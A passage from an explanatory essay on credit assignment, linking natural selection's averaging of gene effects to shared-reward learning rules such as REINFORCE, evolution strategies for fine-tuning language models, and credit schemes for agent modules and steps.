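The survivors include 320 of the 500 organisms with A (64%) and 280 of the 500 with a (56%). A's share of the population therefore rises from 50% to 320/600, or 53.3%. If p is the variant's frequency before selection, the general rule is

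change in p = p × (1 − p) × (average effect) / (average survival),

which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.08/0.6 = 0.033. Only whole organisms lived or died, but A's frequency changed exactly as this rule for a single gene predicts.

A variant's average effect changes as the population does. B is now at 70%, so if the variants combine at random again, A's average effect in the next generation will be 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points. If B had started at 20%, A's average effect would have been −4 points and A would have become rarer.

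Dawkins also considered rowers whose value depends on their companions. Some speak only English and others only German, and a crew rows well only if its members understand one another. Suppose each boat has two rowers, and an all-English boat scores 10, an all-German boat 12 and a mixed boat 0. Rowers multiply in proportion to their boats' scores. If 60% of the pool speaks English, an English speaker has an English-speaking partner 60% of the time and averages 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A German speaker averages 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. English speakers become more common, which raises their average further, until no German speakers remain, even though all-German boats score higher than all-English ones.

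Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*, proved a similar result for genes. They modelled an infinitely large sexual population with thorough shuffling of genes and no new mutations. Average fitness rises until everyone has the same combination of variants, one that no single change would improve. But a combination several changes away may be fitter. An asexual population that starts with every combination ends up with the fittest, because its members pass on their combinations whole. A sexual population can miss it because shuffling breaks up good combinations as well as bad ones.

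### Recombination and hitchhiking

In sexual species, recombination puts genes into new combinations by giving each offspring a mixture of its parents' genes. In asexual species, offspring inherit all of one parent's genes, so a new mutation stays with the genes it arose with.

A harmful mutation can then spread by hitchhiking with a beneficial one, as long as the combination is advantageous overall (Gray and Goddard, 2012, *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*). For example, if a mutation that lowers fitness by 2% arises in an organism with a new mutation that raises it by 5%, the two together give an advantage of about 3%, and both become more common. The same difficulty arises with any two parts that always appear together.

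McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, measured hitchhiking in baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. They grew populations for about 1,000 generations and made some mate every 90 generations. The sexual populations adapted faster. They then sequenced four sexual and four asexual populations and followed their new mutations. They counted a mutation as fixed if its frequency was above 80% at the end.

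| | Asexual populations | Sexual populations |
|---|---|---|
| New mutations detected | 183 | 167 |
| Mutations fixed | 143 (78%) | 27 (16%) |
| Share fixed, if the mutation changed a protein | 79% | 22% |
| Share fixed, if it was in a gene but left the protein unchanged | 74% | 0% |

Mutations that leave the protein unchanged usually make little difference to fitness. In the asexual populations, they were almost as likely to become fixed as mutations that change the protein, which suggests that most mutations that became fixed there spread because of other mutations in the same genome.

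To measure the average effect of each mutation, McDonald and colleagues crossed evolved yeast with its ancestor. Recombination produced offspring with many different combinations of the mutations, and the researchers tracked each mutation's frequency for 70 generations. Each group of mutations that had become fixed together in an asexual population included at least one beneficial mutation, but some also included clearly harmful ones. They found no harmful mutations among those fixed in the sexual populations.

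One apparent exception was a mutation in the gene MET2, which became fixed in a sexual population even though it was harmful when the researchers put it into the ancestor. The mutation was beneficial in the evolved yeast, so judging it by its effect in the ancestor would have led to the wrong explanation of its success.

It is less clear how often hitchhikers are harmful. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* (2024) discusses an earlier study by Buskirk and colleagues of 116 hitchhiking mutations in asexual yeast. About 80% appeared neutral, about 3% were significantly harmful and only one mutation lowered fitness by more than 1%. But the 2024 study estimated that 88% of new mutations lower fitness by less than 1%, which is too small an effect for most laboratory tests to detect. Many of the apparently neutral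 hitchhikers may therefore have been slightly harmful, and their combined effect could be considerable.

A gene can also hitchhike with mutations that it helps to cause. In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) followed a "mutator", a defective gene that raises the mutation rate. Within 150 generations, it became more common in every asexual population of diploid yeast, which has two copies of each chromosome, and declined towards loss in every sexual one. Recombination would have separated the mutator from any beneficial mutations it produced. However, the mutator also declined in asexual yeast with one copy of each chromosome, and it directly reduced fitness by enough to explain a decline without recombination. The yeast sequences of McDonald and colleagues are therefore better evidence of recombination's effect.

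Recombination can also bring good variants together. In *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, Scheuerl and Stelzer (2017) took rotifers, tiny aquatic animals, that had adapted either to scarce food or to salty water, and exposed them to both conditions at once for 60 days. Mixed populations, which could combine variants for both conditions, improved. Populations adapted to only one condition did not, although they also reproduced sexually. They suggest that combining good variants matters most early in adaptation, and that removing harmful ones may become more important later.

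### Mixability

Even with recombination, a population contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of its genes. A variant that does well in those combinations might do badly in the rest. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, tested how well selection picks out variants that are better across all combinations, including those that don't yet exist. They define a variant's mixability as its average fitness over all possible combinations, weighted equally. The difference in mixability between two variants of a gene is the average change in fitness from replacing one with the other, with the same equal weighting.

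Their simulated organisms had 12 genes with two variants each, which allows 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. The researchers gave each combination a random survival probability, typically within 0.15 of 0.7, then adjusted these probabilities so that one variant of the first gene was better on average than the other by a chosen percentage.

Each run started with 2,000 organisms divided between two clones that carried opposite variants of all 12 genes. In the asexual runs, each clone copied itself. In the sexual runs, members of one clone mated with members of the other, and each offspring received a random mixture of their genes. After one generation, the researchers checked whether the better variant had become more common relative to the other. Chance alone would produce this result in half of the runs.

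| Average advantage of the better variant | Asexual runs in which it gained | Sexual runs in which it gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 52% | 60% |
| 4.65% | 56% | 82% |
| 11% | 64% | 99% |

The asexual runs compared only two combinations of genes. With an advantage of 11%, organisms with the better variant have an average survival chance of about 0.74, and those with the other variant about 0.66. But individual combinations typically differ from these averages by 0.15, so the clone with the worse variant often wins because of its other 11 genes. A larger asexual population doesn't help, because it only contains more copies of the same two combinations. In the sexual runs, larger populations tested more combinations, and selection was more accurate.

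Starting with two clones makes the task especially hard for the asexual population, which would have done better with hundreds of different clones. The researchers chose this start because thoroughly mixed genes would have given the asexual population the benefit of earlier sex. In other simulations, they started sexual populations of 2,000 with random combinations and increased the number of genes to 20. Each population could then test only a small fraction of the more than a million possible combinations, but selection still picked the better variant about as often as before.

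These results depend on one variant being better on average, which the researchers ensured by adjusting the survival chances. Without that adjustment to the 4,096 random figures, the two variants' averages would typically have differed by less than 1%, and with more genes the difference would have almost disappeared. Vasylenko and colleagues accept that if genes interacted at random, success in the existing combinations couldn't be used to predict success in others. If genes didn't interact at all, a variant would have the same effect in every background, so selection wouldn't need to sample many backgrounds to find its average effect. (Recombination would still be useful for separating the variant from its companions.) The researchers therefore conclude that if this benefit of sex is important in nature, interactions must be common and "structured", meaning not too complex. The simulations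 show what would follow if interactions were like this, but they don't test whether those between real genes are.

According to Vasylenko and colleagues, mixability also inspired dropout, a method of training neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues developed. Dropout temporarily switches off a random half of the network's units at each training step, which discourages units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units.

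### Genes and multiplicative weights

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, showed that under certain conditions, selection in a sexual population is equivalent to the multiplicative weights update algorithm. Computer scientists use this algorithm to choose repeatedly among several options. It begins by giving each option a weight. After every round, as *Making the most of potential* (2021) sets out, the new weight is

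old weight × (1 + η × payoff) / total,

where η is a positive number that controls the size of the steps, and dividing by the total makes the new weights add up to 1. Options with higher payoffs gradually gain weight at the expense of the others.

A gene's options are its variants, and each variant's weight is its frequency in the population. Selection multiplies each frequency by the variant's average fitness and divides by the average fitness of the whole population. In the earlier example, A's new frequency is 0.5 × 64/60 = 53.3%. An earlier paper, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain et al., 2012), describes the genes as players in a game. Each gene's strategies are its variants, and all the genes in an organism receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness.

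The equivalence assumes free recombination and weak selection, where weak selection means that all combinations have nearly the same fitness. Selection must be weak because it creates associations between genes. Among the 600 survivors in the example, 40% have both A and B, but random combination would produce 53.3% × 70% = 37.3%. One round of mating with free recombination halves this excess of 2.7 points. When selection is weak, the excess is so small that the frequencies of the separate variants almost completely determine how common each combination is.

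A population can thus carry out a well-known learning algorithm without any organism calculating anything, but this doesn't guarantee a good result. Edhan and Hellman point out that Chastain and colleagues didn't prove that the process settles down or that it always increases fitness. In Edhan and Hellman's own model it does both, but it may stop at a combination that is only locally best, as the rowers did when they all became English speakers. Barton, Novak and Paixão, in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*, add that whether the equivalence explains the success of natural selection or of the algorithm depends on one's perspective.

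### Cause or bookkeeping?

Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a gene's average fitness explains evolution or only describes its results. Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin argued for the second view in a 1982 article. Their main example was a gene that is beneficial in one copy and harmful in two. The sickle-cell variant is an example in places with malaria, because one copy protects against malaria and two cause sickle-cell disease.

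Suppose that 90% of people with no copies of the sickle-cell variant survive to adulthood, 100% of those with one copy and 10% of those with two. (These figures are invented.) If the sickle-cell variant has a frequency of 10% and people mate at random, it occurs with a normal partner 90% of the time. Its average survival rate is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 10% = 91%.

The normal variant's average is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 100%, which is also 91%. The two variants have equal fitness, so their frequencies stay the same. Someone who looked only at these averages would miss the selection that still occurs, since 9% of children die in every generation and their risk depends on which pair of variants they have.

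In *Reply to Rosenberg on Genic Selectionism*, Sober and Lewontin repeated their main criticism, that Dawkins and the biologist George Williams had confused a mathematical model that gives the right answers with a theory of what causes evolution. A model can assign fitness values to single genes even when selection acts on pairs or larger combinations.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended gene selection in 1988 by treating a gene's companions as part of its environment. Thick fur helps an animal in a cold climate and harms it in a hot one, but it affects survival in both. Likewise, the sickle-cell variant helps its carrier when paired with the normal variant and harms its carrier when paired with another sickle-cell variant. On this view, a gene's average effect summarises several real effects.

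This is a good defence of the claim that genes have effects, and it fits the earlier conclusion that a part's effect is definite once someone specifies the background. But the defence relies on the separate effects, which don't show in the average of 91%. The average is enough to predict the next generation's gene frequencies, but a biologist needs the survival rate for each pair to explain why particular children die.

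The biologist Ernst Mayr had a more basic objection. He argued that selection can never act directly on a gene, because genes don't exist on their own in nature, and that many genes have different fitness values in different genotypes. Dawkins's rowers never race alone either, yet the coach still ends up with better ones. Mayr was right about what selection acts on, but this doesn't settle what becomes more common as a result.

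The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that philosophers now usually separate these questions using David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors. Replicators, such as genes, are what gets copied. Interactors are the things whose encounters with the environment determine which replicators get copied, and organisms are the usual example. Mayr's objection is about interactors, while Dawkins's main claim is about replicators, so both can be largely right.

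### When mating is local

Bar-Yam objects to the predictions themselves. Calculating a variant's average fitness from overall gene frequencies assumes that every organism draws its genes from one well-mixed pool, a simplification physicists call a mean-field approximation. But many animals and plants mate close to where they were born, and others prefer mates similar to themselves.

Bar-Yam imagines the rowers standing in a line. The coach fills the boats from the front and sends the winners to the back, so rowers stay near others from the same part of the line. Patches of English and German speakers form, and both languages last far longer than they would in a mixed pool.

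With the scores used earlier, the averages can even favour the language that scores lower when partners match. If 60% of the pool speaks English, random mixing gives English speakers an average of 6 points and German speakers 4.8. But if the same pool stands in large single-language patches, nearly all the rowers have partners who speak their own language, so English speakers average almost 10 points and German speakers almost 12.

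Bar-Yam presents this as a breakdown of the gene-centred view of evolution, but the example doesn't support so strong a claim. Each language still has an average score, which you can calculate if you know which rowers share boats, but no longer from the overall frequencies alone. The same is true of asexual yeast, where a mutation's success depends on the genome in which it arose.

### Where the information is

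In the example with A and B, 240 of the 300 organisms with both variants survived. The survivors carry no record of whether A, B or luck saved them, and their genes are identical to those of the 60 that died. An organism has no mechanism for scoring its genes, unlike a learning system that contains an evaluator. The evidence that A helped on average is the rise in its frequency across the population from 50% to 53.3%, which can't be observed in any single organism.

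Over many generations, such changes do affect what each organism inherits. Barton and colleagues describe genomes as the product of information accumulated from the largely random survival and reproduction of past organisms. An organism's genes are mostly ones that did well in its ancestors, but its genome doesn't show which of them helped those ancestors survive and reproduce, or which other genes were present when they did.

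Storing information in frequencies works best in a large population. A variant with a 1% advantage and a frequency of 50% gains about 0.25 percentage points in a generation. If the next generation has 1,000 members, chance typically moves the frequency by about 1.6 points, which hides the gain. With a million members, chance typically moves it by about 0.05 points. In a conference abstract, Chastain and colleagues suggest that tracking gene frequencies accurately might require large populations, but they base this on how hard such processes are to simulate on a computer.

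## Can a system learn if every part gets the same reward?

Natural selection estimates a gene variant's average effect by testing it in many organisms. A single machine can do something similar by testing its parts over many trials. On each trial, it varies every part at random and sends them all the same reward, called a global reward. If the reward is high, each part becomes more likely to repeat what it did.

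### The REINFORCE rule

The computer scientist Ronald Williams described a family of such learning rules in 1992 and named it REINFORCE. In the simplest case, the system consists of units that switch on or off at random, independently of one another. A unit has a probability p of being on. Let a be 1 if it is on in a given trial and 0 if it is off. After the trial, every unit receives the same reward R and adjusts a number θ that controls its p:

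change in θ = η × (R − b) × (a − p)

As before, η sets the size of the steps. The baseline b is usually the average of recent rewards. As θ rises, p rises along the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps p between 0 and 1.

Each unit becomes more likely to repeat its last state, on or off, after a better reward than usual, and less likely to repeat it after a worse one. This is close to Minsky's suggestion of giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, except that each unit multiplies the shared reward by its own departure from its usual behaviour.

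Suppose the carpenter and the painter each toss a coin every morning to decide whether to work. The four possible days are equally likely, and the takings average 55 pounds. The table shows how the rule adjusts the painter.

| Who is at work | Takings minus 55 | Painter's a − p | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −35 | −0.5 | +17.5 |
| Carpenter only | +5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Painter only | −25 | +0.5 | −12.5 |
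| Carpenter and painter | +55 | +0.5 | +27.5 |

On two of the four days, the rule makes the painter less likely to come in, although the painter always adds to the takings. But the products average +7.5, so over many days the painter comes in more often. Without the baseline, the products would be −10, −30, +15 and +55, which have the same average but vary more, so learning would be less steady.

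The general proof takes only a few steps. Let R_on be the average reward when a unit is on and R_off the average when it is off. The unit is on with probability p, when a − p is 1 − p, and off with probability 1 − p, when a − p is −p. The average of R × (a − p) is therefore

p(1 − p)R_on − (1 − p)pR_off = p(1 − p)(R_on − R_off).

The baseline doesn't affect this average, because a − p averages zero. Since the units switch independently, R_on − R_off is the unit's average effect over the backgrounds the other units produce. For the painter this effect is 30 pounds, and 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. Fisher's formula for the change in a gene's frequency is the same, except that it also divides by average survival.

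It is also the slope of the average reward with respect to θ. The average reward is pR_on + (1 − p)R_off, which rises by R_on − R_off for each unit of p, and on the S-shaped curve p rises by p(1 − p) for each unit of θ. REINFORCE is right on average, in that each unit's average step is proportional to how fast the average reward rises with that unit's θ. This holds however strongly the units interact, and no unit needs any information about the others.

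But following the slope doesn't always lead to the best result. Like the rowers who all became English speakers, the units can settle on a combination that no single change would improve. Under a parity rule, if every unit starts with p at 1/2, each unit's average effect on the reward is zero, so no unit's p moves consistently up or down.

### The cost of sharing a reward

A rule that is right on average may still need many trials, because the score mixes each part's effect with the effects of the other parts that varied at the same time. Suppose n parts are each on half the time, independently, and each adds c points to the score when on. To find one part's effect, we compare the average score when it was on with the average when it was off.

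Each of the other n − 1 parts adds c²/4 to the variance of the score. With T trials, each of the two averages covers about T/2 of them and so has a variance of (n − 1)c²/(2T). Their difference has twice that variance, which gives it a standard error of

c × √((n − 1)/T).

For the effect c to be twice its standard error, the number of trials T has to be 4(n − 1), where n is the number of parts. That is 400 trials for 101 parts and about 4 million for a million parts. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of parts, although the same trials can be used to estimate every part's effect.

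If the parts have unequal effects, the number of trials depends on how many of them matter. Detecting a part with effect c takes a number of trials equal to four times the sum of the other parts' squared effects, divided by c². In a system of 1,000 parts, where ten have an effect of 1 and the rest have an effect of 0.01, detecting one of the ten takes about 36 trials, because the 990 weak parts add almost no noise. Detecting one of the weak parts takes about 400,000. A global reward can therefore improve a large system quickly if a few parts have most of the effect, even though it gives almost no information about the others.

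### Varying weights or varying units

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results, and the network learns by adjusting the weights. Weight perturbation adds a little random noise to every weight, measures the change in the score, and moves the weights in the direction of the noise if the score improved or in the opposite direction if it fell. Node perturbation adds the noise to the units' totals instead. A weight affects the score only through its unit's total, and changing the weight changes that total in proportion to the weight's input, so multiplying the estimated effect of changing the total by the input gives an estimate for the weight.

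Justin Werfel, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung compared node perturbation and weight perturbation with gradient descent in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Linear Feedforward Networks* (2005). Gradient descent calculates each weight's effect from the errors in the outputs, without random trials. The researchers studied a single layer of units whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, and used the best step size for each method. Node perturbation was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs. Weight perturbation was slower again by a factor equal to the number of inputs.

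| Method | What varies at random | Relative learning time with 100 inputs and 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Nothing | 1 |
| Node perturbation | 10 totals | 10 |
| Weight perturbation | 1,000 weights | 1,000 |

These factors match the noise calculation, since learning time grows with the number of things that vary. They also show that knowing how a system is built can speed up learning. Node perturbation uses the same single score as weight perturbation, but it is 100 times faster here because it makes use of how weights act through units. Werfel and colleagues warned that the results depend on the task and the inputs, so the factors won't be the same for every network.

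Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give an exact formula for the noise in weight perturbation when the score changes linearly with the weights. If the experimenter tests N random directions, the average squared error of the estimated gradient (the slopes of the score, one for each weight) is (mn + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient, where mn is the number of weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 17 million directions to bring the error down to the size of the gradient itself.

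### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained modern language models with billions of weights by weight perturbation, testing only 30 random directions at each step. By the reckoning above, this should be impossible with so many weights.

Their method belongs to a family called evolution strategies. At each step, they made 30 copies of a model, added different random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and gave each copy one score for its answers. They then expressed the scores as distances from the average, in standard deviations, and moved the original model by

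α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀)/30,

where ε₁ is the first copy's noise, Z₁ is its adjusted score and α sets the size of the step. Every parameter in a copy receives the same score, and only its own noise determines which way that score moves it.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. PPO and GRPO vary the words the model writes instead of its parameters, then use backpropagation to calculate how to change each parameter. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by five of the seven models. For GRPO, it shows the better result from two settings.

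| Model and number of parameters | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of training examples, counting repeats. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout, so the comparison probably didn't favour their own method.

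Other results are more mixed. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a faster version of evolution strategies that uses a simpler kind of noise to save memory and computation. With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 35% on Countdown, against 23% for GRPO. But those tests used RWKV, a type of model that makes it easy to run many copies at once. On the more common Qwen models, the two methods performed about equally well. EGGROLL also raised the score of a model with 14 billion parameters from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one, but GRPO needed too much memory to be run for comparison.

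### Why 30 copies can be enough

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the noise formula implies that the random part of each step is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. *Hyper-ES* (2026) similarly argues that nearly all random changes to such a model are almost at right angles to the direction that would improve it. It proposes instead searching a much smaller space built from directions already known to help.

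However, random movement does harm only if the score curves in the direction of the movement. Near the top of a ridge, for example, a step to either side lowers the score. If the score instead changed in a straight line in every direction, the random part of a step would raise it as often as it lowered it, and the useful part would still add up over many steps.

Suppose the score curves equally sharply in k directions, including the one that improves it fastest, and is nearly straight in all the others. The random movement spreads over billions of directions, so only a tiny part of it falls in those k. With N copies and the best step size, the average gain per step is then roughly

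1/(1 + k/N)

of the gain from a perfectly accurate gradient. If k is 10, then 30 copies achieve about 75% of the possible gain, and 1,000 copies achieve 99%. The total number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) supports an explanation of this kind. In its experiments, the improvement per step stopped growing at a population of about 30, even though the noise was still far larger than the signal. Large random changes to a language model's parameters had little effect on its performance. The paper also found that training can succeed when the altered copies are no better than the original, because the method uses only the differences between copies. Even if all 30 do worse, moving towards the least bad ones can still help.

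Qiu and colleagues had suggested that small populations might work because language models have a low "intrinsic dimension", meaning that fine-tuning requires changes in relatively few directions. This may not hold for a model that hasn't yet learned anything. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, a population of two did much worse than larger ones, and they raised the population to 1,048,576. The model then predicted text slightly better than a conventional model with the same number of layers trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits of error per byte against 3.58). But it used about 180 times as much computing time, and the two models had different designs, so the difference in error can't be attributed to the learning method alone.

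How the experimenter processes the scores also affects how many copies are needed. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) trained models with only two copies at a time and scored each answer as right or wrong. Training failed or went badly when they divided the scores by their standard deviation, but several models improved when they skipped that step. With two copies, the division turns any difference into the same pair of scores, +1 and −1, whether one copy got one more answer right than the other or 50 more.

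Kaya and Hashemi improved EGGROLL by changing the baseline. The original version tests each random direction twice, once adding the noise and once subtracting it. They tested each direction once and compared its score with the average of the other copies. This halved the squared error for the same number of tests. In the same running time, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 79% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71% with the original version.

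Evolution strategies may also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares evolution strategies with GRPO, cites a paper by Abdi and colleagues called *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. Large random changes to the weights would naturally make a model lose abilities it had before fine-tuning, because a change that makes no difference to Countdown puzzles could still affect translation, and a reward for solving the puzzles would not correct the damage. A result from Qiu and colleagues is more reassuring. When they trained a model to give short answers, evolution strategies earned about the same reward as GRPO but changed the model's answers to new questions about half as much, by a standard measure. However, this test covered only one kind of question.

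### Equal credit for an agent's modules

Language-model agents, which use tools such as calculators and databases to complete tasks, usually have far fewer adjustable parts than a neural network has weights. This makes it practical to estimate each part's contribution separately, and recent experiments have tested whether doing so helps.

*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that divides money among ten shares. Its three modules are a planner, a set of tools and a memory of past decisions. In the standard version, only the memory module learns, by choosing among several ways of retrieving past cases. Under uniform credit, its reward is the result of the whole agent's decision.

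The main alternative replaced half of this reward with an estimate of the module's own contribution. The estimate was a weighted mixture of three scores:

- 20% came from a record of what the module did, such as the share of retrieved memories that proved useful.
- 30% came from a counterfactual score, the change in the result when a default version replaced the module.
- 50% came from the module's Shapley value, calculated from all eight combinations of the three modules.

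In another version, a language model estimated how much credit each module deserved. The researchers measured performance by the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the variability of returns), averaged over five runs.

| Credit method | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.13 |
| Language model's judgement | 1.49 |
| Mixture of three scores | 1.04 |

The exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable because each final test covered only 28 trading periods and the paper's appendices give figures that conflict with the main results. In the appendices, after corrections to the credit code, the mixture scored −0.07 and the language model's judgement −0.53, though uniform credit came first in both sets of results. The main comparison also doesn't show whether the Shapley value or another ingredient caused the mixture's poor result.

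The design also favoured uniform credit, because the planner and tools weren't learning, so changes in them added little noise for targeted credit to remove. When Xu and colleagues let the agent learn which individual tools to use as well, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.43. They attributed this to having too little data, since the agent had only 208 trading periods to learn about 120 combinations of tools and shares. Learning from a shared reward takes more data when the system has more parts to learn about.

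Ge (2026), in *Coverage, Not Credit*, tested a different use of credit, which was to decide which part of a system to experiment on. The system was an agent with four modules, which planned the task, selected a tool, called it and wrote the answer. Ge trained the modules with evolution strategies and was limited to four pairs of trials at each step. Ge compared giving each module one pair with concentrating the trials on the module that seemed to blame for recent failures.

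| How Ge assigned the trials | Average success during training |
|---|---|
| One pair for each module | 84.2% |
| More pairs for modules with more blame | 82.8% |
| All pairs for the module with the most blame | 83.9% |
| All pairs for a random module | 76.8% |

Only the last result was clearly different from equal treatment. In a simulation where Ge knew which module was weakest, concentrating trials on that module brought no detectable benefit. The extra trials gave a more precise estimate of how to change the module but didn't make each change larger. But performance fell in proportion to how often the weak module received no trials. The one exception to the main result was on tasks with unfamiliar functions, where agents trained with more trials for the blamed modules succeeded 4.7 percentage points more often than those with equal trials, although this comparison included only six runs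 of each.

### Equal credit for the steps in a task

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, asked a similar question about the steps an agent takes over time, rather than the parts of a system. There too, one final result is used to train every step.

In one experiment, an agent handled requests to a shop, such as exchanging an item. It had to look up the customer, the order and the replacement before it could record the exchange. Successful attempts took five to eight necessary steps, but the automatic checker examined only the shop's database. In 98% of attempts, all the progress visible to the checker came from the single step that changed the database.

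For each run, the researchers collected one batch of attempts and trained separate copies of the agent on it, using different ways of assigning credit. They then measured the average share of the required database changes each copy made on new tasks.

| Training | Share of required changes made |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Reward only for complete success | 48.4% |
| Partial marks, with equal credit for every step | 56.3% |
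| Partial marks, with credit for steps with visible progress | 51.0% |
| Partial marks, with the same concentrated credit on random steps | 51.3% |

In the last two rows, targeting the steps with visible progress worked no better than choosing steps at random, which suggests that the harm came from leaving most steps without credit. However, there were only four or five runs of each kind, and the results are compatible with either method being several percentage points better.

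In a larger experiment, with 20 runs and a different model and set of tasks, the researchers varied how widely they spread the same total credit. The table compares the success rates with those from spreading the credit over every step.

| Steps that received credit | Difference in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One | −4.8 |
| About three, where the checker could see progress | −1.7 |
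| All uses of tools, about five or six | +1.0 |

The +1.0 difference could be chance, so covering every tool use was about as good as covering everything. Giving each step the full reward, instead of dividing it among the steps, added another 3.3 points.

### When targeted credit wins

When every step gets equal credit, an irrelevant step is rewarded on some trials and penalized on others, and over many trials these errors cancel out. Targeting credit to particular steps reduces this noise, but if the targeting rule gives no credit to a necessary step, more trials won't correct the omission. Targeting should therefore work better than equal credit only when it covers nearly all the steps that matter.

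Zhou and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 12 steps. Only some steps were necessary, and each necessary step counted only if all the earlier ones were right. The researchers varied the proportion of necessary steps that the checker could assess separately. When it could assess none of them, targeted credit scored 43 percentage points below equal credit, and when it could assess all of them, targeted credit scored 36 points above. Targeted credit began to score higher when the checker could assess about 81% of the necessary steps. For chains of different lengths, this threshold was between 75% and 91%.

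The shop tasks were far below it, at about 15%, and the tasks in the larger experiment were at about 40%. Targeted credit still didn't beat equal credit when the researchers gave a real agent's training process extra information about which steps were correct, so they have shown the crossover only in simulation. Their comparisons on real models also covered just one update each. Over longer training, the agents would produce different attempts, and the effects of the credit rules could grow or shrink.

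These agents had only a few modules or necessary steps, so sharing one reward added relatively little noise. In a system with thousands of parts that all matter, the noise would be much greater, and a signal that removed it without leaving out any necessary part would help more. Difference rewards are one attempt at such a signal.

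## How can each part be given a signal of its own?

A signal that depended mainly on what one part did would be less noisy than a shared reward, but it requires information beyond the system score. That information can come from a designer's knowledge of the task, the system's equations or extra trials, and each of these can be misleading.

### Subgoals

Allen Newell doubted that a chess program could learn from results alone. A game has only three possible results, so the result provides at most log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of information about all the decisions in the game. In a passage that Minsky quotes, Newell proposed breaking the problem into goals and subgoals. When the program achieved a goal, it would reinforce the rules that had suggested the subgoals leading to it, and when it failed, it would inhibit them. Each game would then provide many small evaluations instead of one. Minsky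 agreed that for complex problems we need to define success "in some rich local sense".

A teacher might have given Friedberg's machine this kind of help by rewarding it for fetching the first bit, whether or not the rest of the program worked. But anyone who can write a full list of such subgoals already knows most of how to write the program. A subgoal can also conflict with the real goal. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces will take a bishop that its opponent offers as bait.

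Newell's doubts about learning from results turned out to be too strong. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human, using only the rules and the results of games against itself. But it needed tens of millions of games, and it also learned to estimate its chance of winning from any position, which gave it something to learn from before the game ended.

### Learned evaluators

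Minsky sketched a simple evaluator of this kind in 1961. A unit called U learns which signals from the environment tend to come before a reward, then issues a reward itself when one of them appears. If capturing the queen has usually led to a win, U rewards the program at the capture instead of 30 moves later. Signals that predict the capture can then trigger rewards too, so the learning spreads back towards the start of the game.

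Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky discusses, already had an evaluator that learned from every move. The evaluator scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as mobility and control of the centre. The program also looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it might reach, and used those scores to calculate what the current position was worth if both sides chose their best moves. It then adjusted the weights using the difference between this value and the direct score.

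Minsky warned that the values in a system that rewards itself "may drift to a non-adaptive condition". If an evaluator learns the value of position A from position B and the value of B from A, any two equal values will produce no error, whether they are 0 or 1,000. Samuel's program would have had no errors to correct if it had scored every position as zero. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight on having more pieces than the opponent. An evaluator therefore needs to be checked regularly against real results, or against something the designer knows to be valuable.

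Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes the modern version, called actor-critic learning. The critic learns to predict total future reward, and the actor, which chooses the actions, learns from the rises and falls in that prediction.

Evaluators mainly help assign credit over time, because they score situations rather than parts. If a football team's chance of winning rises from 40% to 55% during one attack, the manager knows the attack went well but still has to work out which of the eleven players deserve credit for the increase.

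### The bucket brigade

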